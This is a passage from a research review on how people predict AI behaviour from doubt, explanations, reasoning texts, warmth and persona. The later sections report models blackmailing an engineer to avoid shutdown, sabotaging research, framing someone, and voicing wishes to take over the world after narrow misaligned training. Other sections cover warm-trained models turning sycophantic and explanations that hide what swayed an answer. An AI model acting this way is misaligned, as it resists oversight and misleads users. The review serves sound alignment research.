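| System expressed no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| System expressed doubt in the first person | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| System expressed doubt impersonally | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that could be due to chance, though the two wordings didn't differ significantly on either measure. Using the word "I" to admit doubt, a humanlike cue, thus went with better reliance here. It did not make the system seem more humanlike, and people who saw it were less willing to use the system again. Participants' comments suggest one reason the first-person wording may have worked better. More of those who saw it attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations (21%, compared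 with 7% for the impersonal wording). Those who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

In fact the doubt carried no information, because the researchers had assigned it at random. It appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Yet 102 of the 186 people who saw it thought that it showed the system had been unable to answer that particular question. What they gained was general caution, which pays off when half of the answers are wrong. Within the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points on questions that the system got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. On these rough figures, random doubt would stop helping once the system was right more than about 74% of the time:

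8.4 × (1 − r) = 3.0 × r, so r ≈ 0.74

For the impersonal wording, the same calculation gives about 57%. A more accurate system would need to express doubt mainly where it was likely to be wrong.

The study also measured perceived predictability by asking participants how much they agreed that they understood what the system's answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong. The average was about 4 out of 5 ("somewhat agree") in every group that saw the system. But when the system was wrong and expressed no doubt to anyone in a group, people in that group mostly followed it and answered correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the system.

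Giving people more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily change their confidence in an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared interfaces that marked uncertainty at different levels, from single fragments of text to the whole answer. People's confidence in the model's answers was about 3.5 on a five-point scale and did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Whichever interface they used, people were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong.

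### Readable and faithful translations

Mao and colleagues tested whether people prefer a readable translation to a faithful one, as they should if ease of reading decided their judgments. The study had 306 participants and used a prototype called TransLingo, which supposedly translated an English text into Chinese and back into English so that English speakers could compare the result with the original. The researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. ChatGPT wrote the readable versions, which simplified the original, and a researcher then restored lost content to make the faithful ones.

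Half of the comparison used simple stories, and the other half used passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, in a nineteenth-century translation with sentences averaging 72 words. For the stories, people rated the faithful versions higher, at 5.85 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.27 for the readable versions. For the *Meditations*, the ratings were almost the same, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though the readable version had lost far more of the original. Of the content words in either the original or the readable version, only 14% appeared in both, compared with 45% for the faithful version.

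The readable versions didn't do better in either case, which counts against a strong effect of processing fluency. But even the faithful versions were easier to read than the originals, so nobody compared a smooth translation with a clumsy one. More importantly, people noticed omissions in an easy text but apparently not in a hard one, although the original was on the screen both times. Ratings of trust in TransLingo, which included an item about its accuracy on the next task, followed the same pattern. If users can't see that a system has left something out, using it more won't teach them to expect omissions.

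These results are less certain than those of a fully randomized experiment. The researchers collected ratings of the readable and faithful versions at different times between 2023 and 2025, when people's experience with AI was changing quickly. They also used only two texts of each kind, and the stories and the *Meditations* differed in much more than difficulty.

### Following a model's reasoning

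Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, with pauses, second thoughts and apparent insights. Readers may therefore feel they can follow it as they would a person's thinking.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested one part of this question, whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning text led to a later one. They used 30 texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving grade-school math problems. To find the true dependencies, they deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off the random choice of words, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted one.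 Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option of the four was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote about what it should find first. Another option restated the problem, including the 60 meters. A person would probably have drawn on that sentence, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem.

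The 80 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions and could earn a bonus for doing well. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody reached 50%. Experience with AI, a technical education and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. People often agreed, but on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%).

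The test is narrow. If a model uses a fact that appears twice, deleting one copy will change nothing. A filler sentence can affect which sentence comes next without affecting the answer. The models solved all of these problems correctly, and someone who failed every question in the test could still have predicted that. We also don't know how well people would do with a person's notes, since nobody can delete a sentence from someone's thoughts and have them think again. The study shows that readers can't reconstruct how the text was produced, but it doesn't show whether reading the text helps them predict the model's answer.

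### Predicting answers to related questions

Researchers can directly test whether a model's explanation helps people predict its answers. They show someone a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and ask what the model will answer to a related question. If the explanation makes these predictions more accurate, it has what researchers call counterfactual simulatability, where "counterfactual" refers to the changed question. An explanation can pass this test without describing the computation inside the model.

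*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people, using GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that take some factual reasoning. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

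Accuracy may not have improved at all. People made 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without, and the difference was 14 correct predictions, or 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 5 points even if we treat the predictions as independent. The rise in confidence is much clearer, but the explanations may not account for all of it, because people always saw them on the second attempt and might have felt surer after a second look anyway. Confidence was rated on a five-point scale, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they became. Still, people found the system a good deal more predictable, while their accuracy barely changed.

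Participants' notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned the US program that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police work to be dangerous.

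AI models that make the same kind of prediction seem to get more out of explanations. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other models then predicted their answers to similar cases, for example a patient of a different age. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

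normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' reasoning text instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come only from having the question discussed.

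Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

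On these questions, a model might apply much the same criteria from one case to the next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for surprising behavior in ordinary use and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 model explained a short piece of code, it misstated the range of numbers the code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and when the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts. Gemma had usually worked through the steps correctly before giving the wrong range, so someone who read only the steps would have expected a right answer.

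Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain such behavior, using the results of thousands of these experiments. The explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. In models that write out their reasoning, the researchers found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even when the reasoning was visible. These findings are consistent with those of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation that describes a model's usual criteria well can still be a poor guide to its odd mistakes, where users need the most help.

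An explanation can also become more convincing without becoming more informative. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show what a decision depended on by editing the text so that they would decide differently. Larger models were better at finding edits that changed their decisions. But one prompting method made the edits smaller and closer to what people consider relevant, yet less likely to change the decision. A reader who preferred these more sensible-looking explanations would have learned less about the model.

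### Influences that go unmentioned

A model's explanation may leave out what changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave a small and a large Qwen model posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In some prompts, the user added an opinion about the verdict. The researchers selected cases where that opinion had made the model much more likely to agree with it, then asked the model why it had answered that way. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, the small one attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 1% of these cases and the large one in none. A reader of the other explanations would have had no reason to expect a different verdict without the user's opinion.

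The large model did better on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. It attributed its answer to the hint in 38% of the cases where the hint had strongly influenced the answer, and in 3% of those where it had made little difference. The test contained equal numbers of both kinds. If an explanation doesn't attribute the answer to the hint, the chance that the hint mattered is still

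0.62 / (0.62 + 0.97) ≈ 0.39

If the explanation mentions the hint, the chance is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93. A reader therefore learns a good deal from an explanation that mentions the hint, but little from one that omits it.

Readers can also spot a mistake in reasoning text without knowing how the model produced it. In another problem that Levy and colleagues used, the model calculated 20% of a class of 20 students. A reader can check by multiplying that the result is 4, without knowing which earlier sentence led the model to write it.

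## What do users infer from warmth and emotional language?

Many AI assistants write as though they cared about the user. They praise the question, sympathize with bad news and offer to keep helping. When a person talks like this, others learn something about what that person will do. Samson and Zaleskiewicz explain in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) that people first judge whether a stranger is a friend or a foe, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Psychologists call these judgments warmth and competence. Someone seems warm when their goals appear to match one's own.

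A warm colleague will usually mention a problem they notice, and will keep a promise after it becomes inconvenient. A user who interprets an assistant's warmth the same way might expect it to point out a flaw in their plan without being asked, to put their interests ahead of those of the company that runs it, or to be as helpful tomorrow as it was today. None of these expectations is about ability, so a user could be wrong about all of them and still know how often the assistant gets math problems right.

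Emotional language could also have the opposite effect. People with strong feelings have moods, so a user who thinks an assistant has feelings may expect it to behave less consistently than other software.

### Whose side it is on

Samson and Zaleskiewicz tested how much a machine's supposed intentions matter by having 400 US residents play a trust game, like the one in the multi-country chatbot experiment. Each participant had ten tokens, and the researchers tripled whatever they sent to the other player. If a participant sends x tokens and gets back a share f of the tripled amount, they end up with

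10 − x + 3fx

This is more than the original ten only if f is above one third. People who want to make money should therefore send tokens only if they expect at least that much back.

Participants who read that the other player was an AI partner that "wants what's best for you" sent it 6.32 tokens on average. Those who read that it was an AI opponent that wanted what was best for itself sent 3.47. The same descriptions made less difference when the other player was described as human (6.31 and 4.85 tokens). The player's stated skill at the game mattered less than its stated intentions. Participants sent 5.56 tokens to players rated ten out of ten and 4.89 to those rated one out of ten.

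So people act on what they believe an AI system wants. But the researchers told participants what the system wanted, and the system never spoke. A friendly tone would have the same effect only if people took it as a sign of good intentions.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a link between seeing an assistant as a person and believing that it means well. They showed 270 Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines beside a panel in which an AI assistant summarized the post and, for some participants, also checked its facts. Participants then rated how much the assistant seemed like a person, how intelligent it was, and how much they trusted its ability, its integrity (for example, its honesty) and its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart).

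Among people who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as one standard deviation more humanlike rated its benevolence 0.335 standard deviations higher. The corresponding differences for integrity (0.07) and ability (0.02) could each be due to chance. Similarly, in the experiment with the financial adviser, David, perceived humanlikeness was more closely related to trust in his goodwill than in his competence.

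If seeing an assistant as a person causes this difference, it mainly changes forecasts about whose interests the assistant will serve. Experiments in which people predict whether a system will solve a problem would miss that. But Mao and colleagues measured all these opinions in one survey, so a general liking for the assistant could explain the link, as it could with the financial adviser. The assistant's style was also the same for everyone, so the study can't show what a warmer tone would have done. Most people didn't find the assistant very personlike, and the average rating was 2.61 out of 7.

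### Thinking and feeling

People can believe that a system thinks without believing that it feels. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examines how each belief relates to taking a model's advice. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices they saw came from people who had answered the questions earlier.

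Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten of these, such as memory and reasoning, measured intelligence. The other ten, such as happiness and fear, measured what psychologists call experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, people switched to the advice 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by 0.31 percentage points for each point on the rating scale, while those who rated it as more able to feel switched less often, by 1.04 percentage points for each point.

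The second coefficient probably overstates the difference for most participants. The researchers' calculation allowed the two ratings to interact, so the figure of −1.04 seems to apply to someone who thought ChatGPT had no intelligence at all. The interaction was about 0.01, so for someone who gave it the average intelligence rating, the coefficient would be roughly

−1.04 + 0.01 × 59 ≈ −0.45

By this estimate, a person who rated ChatGPT's experience 20 points higher switched about 9 percentage points less often. The estimate is imprecise because the interaction figure is rounded. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relationship as weak.

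They suggest that people may see emotional AI as "volatile, biased, or unpredictable". If they are right, attributing feelings to a system makes it seem less predictable. But they didn't ask participants how predictable ChatGPT was, and the study is correlational, so something else may explain the link. For example, people who more often used social AI apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less of its advice. These users may differ from others in ways that affect both.

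People's reported trust did not match their behavior, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10).

The study also can't show who judged the advice well, because the advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. When the two disagreed, each was right about half the time, so switching was on average no better than staying with the first answer. The questions were also about population figures, which feelings don't help with, but people might prefer a system that seems to feel when they want advice about a divorce.

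### Companion, tool or machine

An experiment can show whether changing people's beliefs about a system's mind changes how they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The "tool" video suggested everyday uses, such as summarizing a text. The "companion" video presented language models as social partners that might be able to connect with people.

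Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave average ratings of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups. The video, which lasted less than five minutes, led people to attribute somewhat greater mental capacities to these systems.

But the companion video did not make people more trusting. Those who watched it rated their trust in language models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70 without a video). This confidence rating is the study's closest measure of perceived predictability. In the earlier research with the puppy and the alarm clock,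 people felt better able to predict things they had described in human terms. Here, practical information about what the systems do and how they work raised a similar kind of confidence, though the researchers did not test whether it was justified.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to most of a new group of 604 people and gave everyone eight difficult factual questions. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For instance, one answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there is completely banned.

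The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% without a video.

The videos made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the machine video followed Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Knowing that a model predicts words may have made them quicker to notice a contradiction, or less willing to overlook one. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its other answers, so this extra caution wasn't necessarily better judgment. In ordinary use, though, a contradiction is usually a good reason to check the answer.

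### Agreeing with a friendly chatbot

The videos changed what people heard about language models, but Theta's style was the same for everyone. Another team varied the warmth of the wording itself in two experiments, with mixed results.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. In the warm version, each answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web.

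When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm, as one would expect if warmth made people think it was more likely to be right. The estimate was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth had no reliable effect on how many questions people answered correctly or on whether they checked other sources. The estimates also adjust for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, which the warm tone could have changed too.

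In the second experiment of *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version of the assistant praised people's questions and used emojis.

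Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. In every version of the experiment, between 54% and 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. When the assistant did not also tailor its explanations to the user's background, the warm version was less persuasive than the neutral one, lowering people's confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade.

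They also point out that people rated even the neutral assistants fairly warm, at 4.49 out of 7. Developers already train most language models to be friendly, so these experiments compared a friendly assistant with a very friendly one. Comparing a cold assistant with a friendly one could show a larger difference.

### Five models retrained to be warmer

Making a model warmer can change its accuracy as well as its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o.

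The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaging 7.43. The article's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, as does the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. That range presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the average increase on each task was lower.

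In an example from Oxford's summary, an original model and its warm version were asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in his bunker in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea of an escape.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, the user says that they have been feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. Such remarks changed the gap between the warm and original models:

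| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The original models also made more errors when users expressed false beliefs, but the effect was larger for the warm models. Researchers call this tendency to affirm users' beliefs, true or false, sycophancy.

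Any additional training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold (direct and unemotional) style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Additional training alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points.

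Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

### Accuracy that depends on the user's mood

These results bear on predictability because warmth training made accuracy depend more on the user's mood. Suppose the original model is right 80% of the time, however the user feels. With the average increases in errors, the warm version would be right about 73% of the time on a plain question and 68% when the user is sad. Someone who had mostly asked it plain questions would overestimate its accuracy when they were sad, and could not tell from its tone that it had become less accurate.

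The user's forecast would be only about 4.5 points too high, but the error would be hard to correct from experience. A user would need to ask about 1,600 questions in each mood, and check every answer, to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

Sycophancy also changes how much a user can learn when a model agrees with them. Suppose a user is right about half of the things they are unsure of, and an assistant agrees with 95% of their true beliefs and 20% of their false ones. When it agrees, the chance that the user is right is

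0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

If warmth training makes the assistant agree with 31% of the false beliefs, 11 points more, and leaves the rest unchanged, the chance falls to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.31) ≈ 0.75

The user should now be less reassured when the assistant agrees, even though it may sound more reassuring.

Projecting human traits onto the assistant wouldn't necessarily mislead the user. People know that kind friends sometimes soften the truth for someone who is upset, and Ibrahim and colleagues expected their result partly for this reason. A user who saw the assistant as such a friend would expect more false comfort when sad, and would be right. Another user might conclude from the same tone that the assistant cares about them, and so expect it to tell them the truth.

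Ibrahim and colleagues measured models' answers, not users' expectations, so nobody knows which of these forecasts is more common. The claim that warmth leads users to misjudge these systems is therefore only an inference. Researchers could test it by asking people who have used a warm or a cold version to predict how it would answer the same question from a cheerful user and a sad one. The findings may not apply to commercial assistants, whose developers may use more elaborate training. Users may also seldom describe their feelings when they ask a factual question.

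Warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used prompts instead of training to make models warmer. With a prompt that asked for warmth throughout, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. A Llama model's accuracy on math rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the detailed prompt helped it reason, but its score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%.

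The researchers present this as a challenge to Ibrahim and colleagues, who had themselves found that prompts had weaker and less consistent effects than training. If the effect of warmth varies this much between models and tasks, a warm tone doesn't reliably indicate either higher or lower accuracy. A user who finds one friendly assistant unreliable about medicine can't assume that another will be too.

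## Does an AI system's persona predict its behavior?

Besides warmth, an assistant's persona may include seeming honest, careful and modest week after week. In people, such traits help predict behavior because they last and tend to go together. Someone who hands in a lost wallet, for example, is less likely than most to cheat on their expenses. If an assistant's traits work the same way, a user who knows its character can predict what it will do in situations they have never seen, and will often be right to expect what a person with that character would do.

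### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, make the strongest case that an AI system's persona predicts its behavior. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that training on human writing teaches a language model to portray many characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

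According to the persona selection model, later training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" mainly settles which character the Assistant is, and users then interact with that character. It makes sense to take the intentional stance toward the character, because the program's replies are predictions of what that character would say, though it may be a mistake to take that stance toward the program as a whole. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, citing versions from 2022 onward.

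Several findings support the idea that an AI system's persona predicts its behavior. One team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin. It had learned a fact about a character and acted on it. Expressed emotions can also go with changes in behavior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse at those times, as a person's might. A spectator could therefore use the panic to predict worse moves.

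Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations of this test, the model before assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences affected even text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, so they seem to be more than a way of talking.

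All this supports predicting behavior from the Assistant's actual traits, which may differ from those a user sees. For example, human writing has many characters who are charming but dishonest, and a model can portray such a character.

### Advice about ethics, and blackmail

The best evidence that traits go together comes from an attempt to stop Claude from misbehaving. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional scenarios where the model works as an agent with a goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. The models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers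 then gave copies of it different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI agent resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Such examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

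In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. The assistant is not threatened with shutdown and has nothing to sabotage. Yet training on these conversations nearly eliminated misbehavior in the tests. The resulting model also did best in a broader audit, where training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehavior. We would expect a person who gives thoughtful advice about breaking rules to resist temptation better than most, and the same inference would have correctly predicted the model's behavior here.

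But the advice had to be very good for the training to work. As the last step in preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as a model with no extra training. To predict this difference from conversation, a user would have to tell excellent ethical advice from advice that was merely sound.

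The small effect of the first set of examples is also hard to explain if training selects a character. The model was trained on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, yet it still gave in 15% of the time. Few people would expect that of someone who had turned down 10,000 bribes. Kutasov and colleagues describe both this result and the success of the advice conversations as surprising. They knew exactly what was in the training data. Users don't, so they are unlikely to be better at predicting which traits will carry over.

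In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the view that Anthropic's training had shaped a particular character and that the model portrayed it less fully under another name. The result also means that a company could build a product on Claude, rename the assistant and get worse behavior under pressure, while users would notice no difference in ordinary chats.

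### Bad code and a bad character

Training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the code had no apparent connection with either.

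Marks and colleagues explain it by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% chance that the Assistant is a decent programmer and a 1% chance that it is a malicious one. Decent programmers slip a security hole into their code 1% of the time, and malicious ones do so 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to

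(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

After a second example, the probability that the programmer is malicious is about 0.96. A malicious programmer is also more likely to want to harm people, so the bad behavior spreads. Real training doesn't actually perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the analogy goes too far.

The explanation also fits the finding that a model did not become broadly misaligned when researchers kept the same insecure code in the training examples but had the user ask for it. A decent programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the examples no longer suggested a malicious one. In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, another team found an internal pattern that was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The misbehavior got worse when the team strengthened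 this pattern and decreased when they suppressed it.

People who think personas are predictive can point out that the bad traits appeared together, much as they would in a person. A user who caught an assistant planting security holes would be right to distrust its advice on other subjects. But the result also counts against relying on a familiar persona, because a small amount of narrow training can change the whole character, and a user who knew the old character would have no warning.

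It also matters whether anyone predicted the result, because an explanation in terms of character can fit many outcomes. If the model had stayed polite and helpful while writing insecure code, we could have said that training had selected the character of a kind but incompetent programmer. Marks and colleagues call the actual result surprising, and they published their explanation afterward.

Predictions made in advance are a better test, and Kutasov and colleagues made one. They expected a model to behave better after training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, even if none of the stories was about blackmail. As they expected, the model committed blackmail less often. In the version with the most such training, the rate fell from 65% of tests to 19%.

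### Self-descriptions and conduct

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, which includes self-control. Models trained as assistants described themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than models without that training. Their answers also varied less between attempts, by about 40% for the Big Five, so by this measure training had given them a fairly steady character.

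The researchers then tested 12 assistant models on tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether the model switched sides on a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The rest measured stereotyping and two aspects of honesty, including whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

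Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. So about one link in eight (0.24 × 0.52) was both significant and in the human direction. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often. Counting all links, significant or not, the match was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen figure was clearly better than chance.

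Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona. They then tested how well the models' questionnaire answers and behavior each predicted which models had received it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by about 1.03, which is no detectable difference. The results varied with the persona's wording, but the largest effect for sycophancy was still only about 1.4. A user of the agreeable version would have had little reason to expect it to give in more often.

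Some answers probably did predict behavior, however, since 24% of the links were significant and only about 5% would be by chance if there were no relation. But the relation often ran in a different direction than knowledge of people would suggest, so expecting a model to behave like a person is a poor way to predict it. Someone who studied that model's own pattern might forecast it better.

The test was also hard to pass, because the researchers compared repeated runs of each model. If a model describes itself the same way every time, its self-descriptions vary too little to compare with its behavior. Even in people, personality questionnaires predict any single act only modestly. The study included no models that reason at length before answering, so newer systems may match their self-descriptions more closely.

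Sometimes a forecast fails because the system stays in character. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues explain such remarks by the many human characters in the training text. A human shopkeeper could make the delivery, but Claude has no body, so a customer who believed the promise would have expected a delivery that could not happen. ChatGPT's promise of a finished spreadsheet may have had a similar origin. The persona selection model can thus explain why a system says things that mislead users about what it will do.

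### Character training with narrow effects

Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers who set out the persona selection model in February 2026, was less encouraging about character training that December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's general judgment, but it agrees with the finding that 10,000 examples of resisting temptation did little to prevent blackmail.

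Training examples may have narrow effects because they fit more than one character, so narrow effects don't show that the Assistant has no character. For example, two employees may file honest expense claims for years, one because she is honest and the other because he fears an audit. Their boss will learn the difference only if the audits stop.

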